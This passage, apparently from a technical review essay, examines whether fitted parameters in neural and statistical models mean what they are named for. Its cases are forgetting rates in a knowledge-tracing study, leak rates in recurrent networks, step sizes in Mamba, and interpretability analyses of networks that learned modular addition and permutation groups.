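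The difficulty of a topic was the share of wrong answers in the same records. The preprint calls the difficulties "independently measured" when it reports their correlation with the fitted forgetting rates, but its own description of the data shows that they were not. The formula for k* makes such a correlation almost unavoidable, because raising Λ lowers steady mastery, which lowers the predicted share of correct answers. A topic with many wrong answers therefore gets a higher fitted forgetting rate, whether or not any student has forgotten anything.

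The model's parameter intended for difficulty, δ, cannot correct for this when mastery is steady, because it is then interchangeable with the forgetting rate, Λ. Suppose β = 1.4, roughly the value fitted to these records, and a = 0.09. With Λ = 0.03 and δ = 0, steady mastery is 0.75 and the probability of a correct answer is σ(1.4 × 0.25) = σ(0.35) = 59%. If Λ triples to 0.09 and δ falls to −0.35, steady mastery drops to 0.50, but the easier questions keep the probability at exactly σ(0.35).

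The records are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Kostanian and Beklaryan represent each answer as a pulse of practice of fixed size, so practice has essentially one intensity and the gains are not identifiable. About 97% of the gaps between answers are shorter than an hour, so there is little rest. In the main analysis, time advances by one step per answer, however long the gap. A "forgetting rate" on this scale therefore describes loss per question answered, and a one-month break counts the same as a one-minute break.

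### Attempts to make the correlation disappear

If the fitted rates reflect forgetting, they should depend on the order of a student's answers. Kostanian and Beklaryan shuffled each student's answers at random, which leaves the error rate of every topic unchanged but removes any trace of learning or forgetting. In the run they used for this comparison, the correlation between the fitted rates and difficulty was 0.845 before shuffling and 0.829 after.

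They also fitted Bayesian Knowledge Tracing in its original form, which does not model forgetting. Its slip probabilities correlated with difficulty at 0.795 and its guess probabilities at −0.699. Students get more answers wrong on hard topics, so any parameter that affects the predicted number of wrong answers can correlate with difficulty.

Next they replaced the count of answers with real elapsed time. They also compared the fitted rates with a better reference than difficulty, the rate at which accuracy on each topic falls as the gap since the last practice grows. The fitted rates correlated with this measure at 0.49 and still correlated with difficulty at 0.79. When they removed the real times again, the correlation with the measured decline was 0.504, so including those times had not improved the match. Perhaps accuracy falls faster on harder topics, in which case rates that track difficulty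 would correlate with the decline without measuring it.

The records do contain signs of forgetting. On the same topic, students answered 75.1% of questions correctly after gaps of less than an hour and 58.9% after gaps of more than thirty days, though some of this difference may come from which students take long breaks. Only 2.4% of answers follow a gap of a day or more, so a fitting procedure that weights every answer equally is penalized little for predicting them badly. This suggests that passive records cannot identify the forgetting signal at the weight it has in the fit, but that an analysis concentrating on the long gaps might extract more from them. This reading is less pessimistic than Kostanian and Beklaryan's own.

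A model with a single forgetting rate of 0.034 per answer for all 39 topics predicted as well as one with a separate rate for each topic. Both had an AUC of 0.6553 on test students, and in both, δ correlated with difficulty at 0.945. The separate rates ranged from 0.031 to 0.085 and hardly changed from one training run to the next. This stability shows that the training procedure settles on the same solution each time, but it is not evidence either way about whether the solution describes students.

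In the most informative control, Kostanian and Beklaryan replaced the answers of all 25,000 students with answers simulated from known forgetting rates. They kept the students' real practice schedules and adjusted δ so that every topic kept its real error rate. In one version every topic had a true forgetting rate of 0.05, and in the other the true rates differed between topics but were unrelated to difficulty. They then fitted the model to the simulated answers.

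| | Same true rate for all topics | True rates unrelated to difficulty | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of fitted rates with difficulty | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Lowest fitted rate | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| Median fitted rate | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Highest fitted rate | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

In the first version, forgetting did not vary, yet the fitted rates spread over nearly the same range as with real answers and followed difficulty almost as closely, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.83. In the second version, the fitted rates correlated with the true ones at only 0.18, or 0.25 after allowing for difficulty, and in three of the five runs the uncertainty interval for the adjusted correlation included zero. The practice schedule and the structure of the model can therefore produce most of the correlation with difficulty by themselves, but not all of it.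 Kostanian and Beklaryan have no explanation for the rest.

The same records also did not show how topics depend on each other. Kostanian and Beklaryan compared the fitted matrix A with an expert-drawn map of prerequisites. The average score was 0.570, where 0.5 is chance, and single runs ranged from 0.534 to 0.609.

### Whether the controls could have detected real forgetting rates

Kostanian and Beklaryan also tried their control on data that contained a real signal, to check that it did not reject everything. They simulated 5,000 students and 39 topics with a designed schedule of isolated practice blocks at two intensities and rests of at least twenty time steps with tests at the beginning, middle and end. The true forgetting rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 per step.

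The first attempt failed because forgetting barely affected the simulated answers. With the planned settings, the fitted rates correlated with the true ones at 0.11 in the original order and 0.10 after shuffling, so comparing the two could not distinguish real data from scrambled data. A model given the true rates predicted the answers hardly better than a model given the same rates assigned to the wrong topics, with a difference in AUC of 0.0005. Even a schedule that meets all the theorem's conditions does not help if the answers contain almost no information about the parameter.

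They then chose settings in which this difference exceeded 0.01, without fitting the model first. In the chosen settings, it was 0.018. After allowing for difficulty, the fitted rates now correlated with the true ones at 0.40 in the original order and 0.03 after shuffling, and the original order gave the higher correlation in all five runs. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing did not reproduce the true rates. The drop in correlation after shuffling shows that the shuffle can detect real recovery, at least when mastery has a strong effect on answers. In these settings β was between 2 and 3.5, compared with about 1.4 on the Junyi records.

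In this experiment, the fitted rates carried some information about the true ones, yet their correlation with difficulty was 0.98 in the original order and 0.99 after shuffling. A correlation with difficulty can thus survive shuffling whether or not the rates contain information about forgetting. The first control, which shuffled the Junyi records, therefore shows that the correlation of 0.83 is not evidence for recovery of the true rates, but it does not establish that recovery failed. The case for failure depends more on the shared rate and on the simulations with known rates.

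The preprint's abstract describes a "sharp boundary" between exact recovery under designed practice and failure on observational records. The boundary looks less sharp once students' answers replace exact measurements of mastery. In the favourable simulation, the correlation between the fitted and true rates was only 0.40, and the fitted rates ranged from 0.044 to 0.073, while the true ones ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. A good schedule makes recovery possible in principle, but how well the rates are recovered also depends on how clearly the answers reflect mastery and how many answers there are.

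The negative result has other limits. All the Junyi results come from a single split of the students into training, validation and test groups. With only 39 topics, the 95% interval for the main correlation runs from about 0.63 to 0.93, so small differences between conditions mean little. The simulations with known rates took most of their other parameters from the fitted model, whose accuracy is in doubt.

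Kostanian and Beklaryan refer to a companion manuscript for several formal results. According to their summary, it extends identifiability to any number of concepts, proves that a single practice intensity leaves the gains undetermined, and proves that steady mastery confounds the forgetting rate with the difficulty of the questions. The last two results follow from short calculations like those above, but the first needs a proof that others can check. As of October 2026, the manuscript appears to be unpublished, and nobody appears to have replicated the study independently. The code and student records are public. Kostanian and Beklaryan disclose that they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write analysis code and to draft and edit text, which is another reason for someone else to rerun the analysis.

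The obvious next step is to collect different data. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models*, an annotated reading list, advises, "When your model is unidentified, do an experiment". Kostanian and Beklaryan propose a live course with scheduled rests and blocks of single-topic practice at varying intensity. Such a course would test students before and after a known period without practice, and a forgetting rate is supposed to describe the effect of that intervention.

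## Learned time constants in recurrent networks

The fitted forgetting rates were weak evidence of how fast students forget. Recurrent neural networks also have decay rates, but these are part of the network itself, and anyone with the trained model can read their exact values. Only their role is uncertain, for example whether the units with the slowest rates are the ones that hold the network's memory.

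A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, and each unit carries a state x from one step to the next. In a leaky unit, the state follows

x(t+1) = (1 − λ)x(t) + λ(input + recurrent input).

The recurrent input is a weighted sum of the outputs of the network's units, and λ is the leak rate. If all input stopped, the state would be multiplied by 1 − λ at each step and would fall to about 37% of its value after roughly 1/λ steps. Researchers therefore call 1/λ the unit's time constant, which is 50 steps when λ = 0.02. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies* (2021) notes that a similar derivation for gated networks, whose units adjust their own decay, ignores the term for new information. In a leaky unit, that term includes the recurrent input, which continues after the outside input stops.

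### Nominal and effective timescales

Consider a single unit that feeds its output, tanh(x), back to itself with weight w. Near zero, tanh(x) almost equals x, so without outside input

x(t+1) ≈ (1 − λ)x(t) + λwx(t) = (1 − λ(1 − w))x(t).

The decay rate is λ(1 − w). For λ = 0.02 and w = 0.9 it is 0.002, so the unit's memory lasts about 500 steps, although its nominal time constant is 50. A unit with λ = 0.004 and w = 0.5 has the same decay rate but a nominal time constant of 250. With λ = 0.02 and w = −1, memory lasts about 25 steps.

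The leak rate λ still matters in all of these units, because doubling it would halve how long each one retains information. But ranking the units by 1/λ would not rank them by how long they retain information, so the name "leak rate" is not enough to establish what the parameter does in the network.

*Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum and affect performance* (Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a single neuron's timescale from one that arises through recurrent interactions. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (2024), the trained time constants seemed too small to explain the memory the tasks required, which suggests the connection weights supplied it.

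Kurikawa (2025), in *Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity*, compared the time constants of a network's units with the timescales of their activity. The network had 160 units with a time constant of 1 and 40 with a time constant of 10, and training changed only the weights and biases. The task was to compare two signals under a rule given by an earlier cue. After training, the average activity timescale was about 23 for the fast units and about 38 for the slow units, so a tenfold difference in time constant produced less than a twofold difference in activity timescale.

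The fast units responded more strongly to the task's signals, yet silencing ten slow units increased the error more than silencing ten fast ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven because ten units are a quarter of the slow group but only a sixteenth of the fast group. Kurikawa silenced units by setting them to zero, which removes any constant input they gave to other units as well as any memory they held.

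### Networks that switch between rhythms

Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, set the leak rates by training. Their networks have 100 leaky units, and the network's output is the average of the units' outputs. A 0.1-second pulse on one of four input channels determines which rhythm the network should produce: theta (4–7 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (14–29 Hz) or gamma (30–50 Hz). The network must then maintain the rhythm for more than four seconds without input. The loss depends only on how much of the output's power lies in the right frequency band, so training can arrive at any internal mechanism that produces the rhythm.

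Twenty networks were trained from different random starting points. Every unit began with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, and training reduced the median to 13.5. In the gamma rhythm, units with shorter time constants tended to oscillate more strongly, with an average rank correlation of −0.82 between time constant and amplitude. The correlation was −0.68 for beta, −0.43 for alpha and −0.15 for theta.

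Much of this pattern would appear even if the fast units had no special role. A leaky unit smooths its input, and for an input oscillating at frequency f it passes on a fraction of about

1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²),

where τ is the time constant in seconds. At 40 Hz, a unit with a time constant of 10 milliseconds passes on 37% of the oscillation and a unit with 50 milliseconds only 8%. At 5 Hz the figures are 95% and 54%. Fast units would therefore show larger gamma oscillations whether they generated the rhythm or merely received it.

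Silencing units can distinguish these possibilities. Yamaguti and Nakamura fixed the output of selected units at each unit's average during the rhythm in question, which stops the unit from oscillating but preserves its constant input to the others. Silencing the fastest 10% of units reduced beta and gamma power to essentially zero in the median network. Silencing the slowest 10% left 96% of gamma power and 79% of beta power. Theta collapsed or weakened greatly whichever 10% they silenced. When they set the slow units' output to zero instead, beta and gamma weakened too, so these rhythms depend on the slow units' constant input, even if not on their oscillations.

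These experiments show that beta and gamma depend on the fast units, at least to get started, since the silencing began with each interval. They do not show that the units' short time constants are the reason. In all 20 networks, the fast units were also more strongly connected to one another, with an average weight size of 0.102 compared with 0.085 among the slow units. Silencing a unit removes the effects of both its connections and its leak rate. Yamaguti and Nakamura never changed the leak rates of a trained network, so their statement that in gamma the time constants "directly dictate functional role" goes further than the evidence.

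They describe three mechanisms of switching. In the first, a different set of units becomes active, and the silencing experiments support this for switches between slow and fast rhythms. In the second, much the same units oscillate, but the average activity of the whole network shifts. They tested this in a network whose beta and gamma units overlapped heavily. Without any input, the network oscillated at 26.6 Hz when started from its average beta state and at 32.0 Hz when started from its average gamma state. Then, in a linear approximation of a representative network, they changed only the units' gains (how strongly each output responds to a small change in state). The predicted frequency moved from beta to gamma while the weights and leak rates stayed fixed. Both tests are interventions, but each covers a single network, and the second uses an approximation.

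In the third mechanism, units keep oscillating in the alpha band after the network has switched to beta, but at different phases, so their alpha oscillations cancel in the average. This happened in 13 of the 20 networks. In the other seven, the units' own alpha oscillations died down. Because the output is defined as the average of the units, no intervention is needed to establish the cancellation, but the measurements do not show what changes the phases. This kind of variation between networks seems to be common. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports two distinct mechanisms for the same kind of memory across more than 35,000 trained networks, and small changes to the task could change which one was more common.

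The networks also behaved like the single unit with strong feedback. After a small disturbance, the slowest-decaying pattern of activity had a time constant of 211 milliseconds in the median network, while the longest time constant of any unit was 72 milliseconds. The pattern's time constant was longer than any unit's in 18 of the 20 networks. The pattern's time constant comes from a linear approximation around a state that the network does not stay in.

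Yamaguti and Nakamura also trained networks whose time constants started at 200 milliseconds or at random values between 5 and 300 milliseconds. The gamma correlation hardly changed, but the theta correlation strengthened from −0.15 to about −0.48. A negative correlation means that slower units oscillate less, which is evidence against Yamaguti and Nakamura's interpretation that networks recruit slow units for slow rhythms when such units are available. Smoothing would explain the negative correlation, because a unit with a time constant of 200 milliseconds passes on only about 16% of the amplitude of a 5 Hz oscillation.

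### Changing a rate and retraining without it

To test the role of the leak rates themselves, an experimenter could change them in a trained network or restrict them during training.

| Change | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| After training, reset all rates to their starting value | Weights | Does the network depend on the rates it learned? |
| After training, give all units the average rate | Weights, average rate | Does it depend on differences between the rates? |
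| After training, permute the rates among units | Weights, set of rates | Does it matter which unit has which rate? |
| Freeze the rates at their starting value and train the weights | Task, starting point | Can training succeed without learning the rates? |
| Train with one shared rate that can be learned | Task | Can training succeed without different rates? |

A failure after resetting would be hard to interpret in the rhythm networks. If every unit had a time constant of 13.5 milliseconds, resetting them all to 50 milliseconds would slow the network by a factor of 3.7 and turn a 40 Hz rhythm into one of about 11 Hz. A failure would then show only that overall speed matters. Giving every unit the average rate largely avoids this problem, and permuting the rates among units also preserves their spread. But training adjusted the weights to the old rates, so almost any rearrangement may reduce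 performance somewhat. A useful control would be to permute another set of parameters, such as the biases, and compare the drop in performance.

Retraining with a different leak rate answers a different question from changing the rate in a trained unit, because retraining lets the weights adapt. Suppose a task requires a memory of 500 steps and training has produced the unit with λ = 0.02 and w = 0.9. Changing λ to 0.004 in the trained unit lowers its decay rate to 0.0004, so its memory lasts 2,500 steps and it fails the task. Training a new unit with λ fixed at 0.004 can produce w = 0.5, which gives 500 steps again. Both experiments are needed to show that the leak rate has a large effect in the trained unit but that the task does not require its particular value.

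The best-known comparison of learned and uniform time constants relies on retraining. In *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021) trained spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses as biological neurons do. The time constants started out either uniform or varied, and training either kept them fixed or adjusted them along with the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their five datasets.

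| Starting values | Learned | Handwritten digits | Gestures | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | 97.4 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| Varied | No | 97.5 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Uniform | Yes | 96.6 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 56.6 |
| Varied | Yes | 97.3 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.1 |

Varying or learning the time constants made no useful difference for images of digits, where timing matters little. For spoken digits, learning them raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, while varied but fixed values raised it by only 2. Perez-Nieves and colleagues compared both with the best shared value they found for that dataset, so a poorly chosen shared value is unlikely to explain the gain.

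The experiment shows that adjustable time constants help these networks learn tasks with a rich structure in time. It doesn't show what any particular time constant does in a trained network. The learned values had a similar distribution whatever the starting values. Perez-Nieves and colleagues regard this as evidence that the distribution is optimal, but it could also reflect a bias in the training method. In one test of changed speeds, they kept the time constants fixed because retraining them could have compensated for the change.

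### Rescaling step sizes in Mamba

Researchers have intervened on a trained network's timescale in Mamba, a family of language models that keep a running state instead of looking back at all earlier text. For one coordinate h of the state, the update is approximately

h(t) = exp(−aΔ(t))h(t−1) + Δ(t)b(t)x(t),

where x(t) is the input at position t and a is a positive parameter. The model computes b(t) and the step size Δ(t) from the input, so the step size is an activation, although its formula contains learned weights. A larger step size makes the model forget faster and also write the new input more strongly, much as λ does in a leaky unit.

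Mamba models perform worse on texts much longer than those they were trained on. Azizi, Kundu and colleagues (*MambaExtend*, 2025) attribute this to the sum of the step sizes, which grows with the length of the text and erases the beginning from the model's state. They multiplied the step sizes by a constant and left all weights unchanged. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using one factor for all layers cut perplexity on texts of 32,000 tokens from about 268 to 23.5. (Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.) Using a separate factor for each layer, fitted on twenty sample texts, cut perplexity to 4.8.

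The step size therefore has a large effect on how the model handles long texts, but it is less clear whether it caused the original failure. In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe that some of the helpful factors were greater than 1, which speeds up forgetting. They attribute the problem to *a*, arguing that parts of the state grow too large on long texts while others vanish, and they rescale *a* instead of the step size.

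Comparing a change in the decay rate a with a change in the step size Δ can separate the step size's effect on how long the state lasts from its effect on how strongly the model writes each new token into the state. If a = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the state lasts about 100 tokens. Halving either number doubles this to about 200, but halving Δ also halves the write strength.

Neither intervention was always better. On long texts from a collection of books, Lu and colleagues found that rescaling the step size in the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave a perplexity of 5.3 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 14.9 for rescaling a. At 64,000 tokens, the perplexities were 1,648 and 19.1 respectively. In a newer model, Mamba2-1.3B, rescaling a was better from 16,000 tokens on. The comparison may be less direct than the equation suggests, because some graph captions give the rescaled quantity as log a, and multiplying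 log a by a factor raises a to a power.

A model can also reach lower perplexity without retaining information from the beginning of a text, since recent words may be enough to predict the next one. In a smaller Mamba model, Azizi and colleagues used 24 factors, one per layer, to reduce perplexity at 64,000 tokens from 46,592 to 5.7. They also tested whether this model could retrieve a five-digit code hidden in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. It succeeded in 22.8% of cases with 24 factors fitted for this task, and in 91.4% with about 36,800 factors, one for each channel in each layer.

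## Reading an addition algorithm from a network's weights

A leak rate has a fixed place in its unit's equation, so changing it changes what the unit does. Most individual weights in a neural network have less meaning than this, because a researcher can change thousands of them together, in the right combination, without changing the network's computation. A causal claim about weights therefore has to be about a property that such changes preserve.

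### Changes to the weights that have no effect

The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a hidden unit that applies it, only the product of the incoming and outgoing weights matters, as in the model y = abx. For example, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 give 3·ReLU(2x), which equals 6·ReLU(x), which is what weights of 1 and 6 give. A factor can be moved from one weight to the other only if it is positive, and the unit's bias must be rescaled along with the incoming weight.

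The order of hidden units is also arbitrary. Swapping units 7 and 300 along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, so "unit 7" in one network has no natural counterpart in another. The weights of an attention head can vary even more without affecting the output. A head compares two positions, with activations x and y, by calculating (W_K x)·(W_Q y), where W_K is its key matrix and W_Q its query matrix. This equals xᵀ(W_KᵀW_Q)y, so the result depends on the two matrices only through the product W_KᵀW_Q. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight leaves that product unchanged, as does multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the transpose of M's inverse.

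Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours some of these versions over others. In the ReLU example, the sum is 4 + 9 = 13 for weights of 2 and 3, 37 for weights of 1 and 6, and smallest, at 12, when both weights are √6. But this preference comes from the training procedure and does not affect what the finished network computes. Weight decay also does not determine the order of the units.

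The product of weights along a path stays the same, as do the activation of a unit as a function of the input (up to scale) and the function from input to output. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, apply this to the last two matrices of a small network. They treat only the product of the two as meaningful, because the network applies one directly after the other.

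### A network that adds modulo 113

The network learned addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It is a transformer, the type used in most language models, and has a single layer. Its input is the two numbers to add, a and b, and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each number into 128 activations, four attention heads bring information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, and 512 ReLU units process the result. The output is a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

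There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds numbers by adding angles:

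1. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
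4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and the sines are −0.866 and −0.5. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is the angle 90°, or 3 o'clock. Step 3 gives the correct answer, 3, a score of 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.866, so a little noise could change which answer scores highest. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, raises the score of 3 to 2 and lowers the scores of 2 and 4 to 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5, which score 1.

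The actual network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

### Which tests intervene on the network

Some of the evidence describes the weights and activations, and some comes from changing the network and measuring its loss. Before any changes, the loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

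| Test | Intervention? | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the embedding into frequencies | No | Only 6 of 56 frequencies matter | An embedding without periodic structure |
| Fit the scores with five cosines of a + b − c | No | 95% of variance explained | Scores with a very different pattern |
| Replace 433 hidden units with fitted formulas, each using one frequency | Yes | Loss rises by 3% | A need for what the formulas miss |
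| Remove the ten directions that the output matrices read from the hidden units | Yes | Loss rises to 5.27 | A second route from the hidden units to the answer |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the scores | Yes | Loss falls by 70% | A need for the other frequencies |

The last test changes the scores after the network has computed them, so it shows which parts of the output contain the answer but not how the network produced them. Replacing hidden units is more informative because it happens halfway through the computation. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the nonlinear function in the attention heads with a straight line, and the loss fell slightly, to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. This supports their account of step 2, in which two heads multiply sines and cosines by scaling information about the numbers with an attention weight that varies with one of them.

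Percentage changes can mislead when the loss is this small. Removing a connection that bypasses the hidden units almost quadrupled the loss, but Nanda and colleagues reasonably disregarded this because the loss was still below one millionth. By the same standard, a 70% fall is not much of an improvement, though it does show that the network could do without everything that was removed.

Four more training runs produced the same algorithm with different frequencies. One network used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only three. The task and the training data do not determine which frequencies a network learns, so a claim about "the frequency-14 units" applies to only one network.

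The explanation also helped account for the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues took versions of the network from earlier in training and kept only the five frequencies. The loss of these restricted versions began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did, so the angle-adding mechanism had been growing while the output still depended mostly on memorised answers.

### Two algorithms that start from the same circle

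A circular embedding does not show how a network adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms. They call the one described above the Clock. The other, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two inputs' positions on the circle.

On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 7 is at 225°, as is the point halfway between 9 and 6. The halfway points for all pairs that add up to 3 lie on a single line through the centre, at either 45° or 225°. Doubling either angle gives 90°, which is 3 o'clock. ReLU units can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which is easier for attention heads.

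The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre of the circle, and the same is true of 4 and 10, although the sums are 0 and 2. In general, its scores are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the first factor shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides. The Clock's scores lack this factor. Several circles with different frequencies can make up for the weakness, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

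Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed at a constant value, and altered the embeddings so that only one circle remained. Accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a − b in the network with constant attention, but did not depend on a − b in the standard transformer. This is a strong test because only the Pizza formula predicts that specific failure.

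Fit alone would have been less convincing because, with one circle left, the Clock formula still explained 75% of the variance in the scores of the network with constant attention, compared with about 99% for the Pizza formula. Removing the key frequencies from the output would probably damage both kinds of network, since both use them.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. As Zhong and colleagues increased the share of ordinary attention relative to constant attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms.

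Many of the networks had no circular embeddings. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test of circularity. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless lists this study among those showing that circular embeddings are a robust regularity.

### The dispute over networks that combine permutations

Addition modulo 113 is a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Applying one rearrangement after another gives a third, which can depend on which was applied first. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that small networks handle every group with a generalisation of the Clock.

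Their explanation uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a so that the product ρ(a)ρ(b) equals ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined operation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them with its ReLU units, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab.

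In a network trained on S₅, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the scores. One was the standard representation ρ, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices. In the units that used ρ, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance in activation, compared with 77% for ρ(a) and ρ(b) together. Yet removing the ρ(ab) part raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the other parts had no effect. The share of a unit's activity that a quantity explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the output depends on that quantity.

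Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this setup but found instead that most units respond to membership in cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place j, and the second moves the object in place k to place 1. The combined rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. In the worked example, the first rearrangement contributes 2j − 6 to a unit's input and the second contributes 6 − 2k. The sum is 2(j − k), which is zero when the places match. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a second unit with the signs reversed is needed to detect when j is less than k. If either unit is active, the object did not end up in place 1. Together, the units for all 25 combinations of starting and final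 place are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation with interventions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network to which that explanation could not apply, and the results again appeared to support it. So although the interventions could have refuted the explanation, passing them was only weak evidence for it.

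Wu and colleagues argue that both teams had correctly described individual units but not how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU units multiply matrices. The coset explanation requires the sum to be zero inside the coset but does not specify how large it must be elsewhere, even though a network with sums near zero everywhere would fail.

In their own explanation, the matrices of a representation permute a small set of points. For the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the network has at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learn the standard representation far more often than another one with matrices of the same size. This explanation accounts for the difference, because the other representation needs at least ten points,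 and therefore at least 100 units instead of 25.

### Proofs of performance as a test

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by trying to prove how accurate the networks are. They took the approach from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which had applied it to a network that finds the largest of several numbers. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network, which must hold even if the explanation is wrong.

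Trying all 120² = 14,400 inputs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation has to make the proof shorter. The program works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong answer.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network can deviate from that margin.
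4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

If the margin is 10 and the real network can deviate by at most 7, the real network's answer must be correct. If it could deviate by 12, the program does not count the input, even if the network answers it correctly. Wu and colleagues' explanation makes step 2 faster because the idealised network has the same margin for every input, so the program needs to run it only once.

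They trained 100 networks on S₅. Trying every input took 2.2 seconds on average, and their proof took 0.75 seconds. Their proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% for all 100.

A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the proof would fail if the real weights were far from the idealised ones. A guarantee of zero is much less conclusive, because the explanation may be wrong or the limit on deviations may be too cautious. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof requires judgement, and they wrote the coset proof themselves, so a better one might exist. Their result shows that the coset explanation is incomplete as they formalised it. It does not show that the units fail to respond to cosets, and all 100 networks had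 both properties that the earlier papers described.

The failures of their proof were also useful. In many of the unexplained networks, they found that some pairs of points had no unit, or that a vector the explanation requires to be constant varied between units. Averaging over interventions might have hidden these differences. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the method measures an explanation's accuracy, through the guarantee, and its simplicity, through the length of the proof. Ablation alone does not measure simplicity.

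### Whether the algorithms share one description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a calculation modulo 12 into calculations modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, 8 + 7 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3, so 8 + 7 equals 3 modulo 12.

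A ReLU unit can detect a remainder. With modulus 12, a unit that follows a cosine wave of frequency 3 is active only for 0, 4 and 8, which leave no remainder when divided by 4 and form a coset. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into equal groups this way, but a unit of frequency 14 is still active for numbers at similar points on its wave. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together determine it.

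They also prove how many frequencies are enough, assuming that each unit follows a single wave. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies for modulus 113 give the correct answer at least a 50% chance of leading every other answer by a tenth of its own maximum score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight would be enough. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five. In networks trained by McCracken and colleagues, the number of frequencies likewise grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

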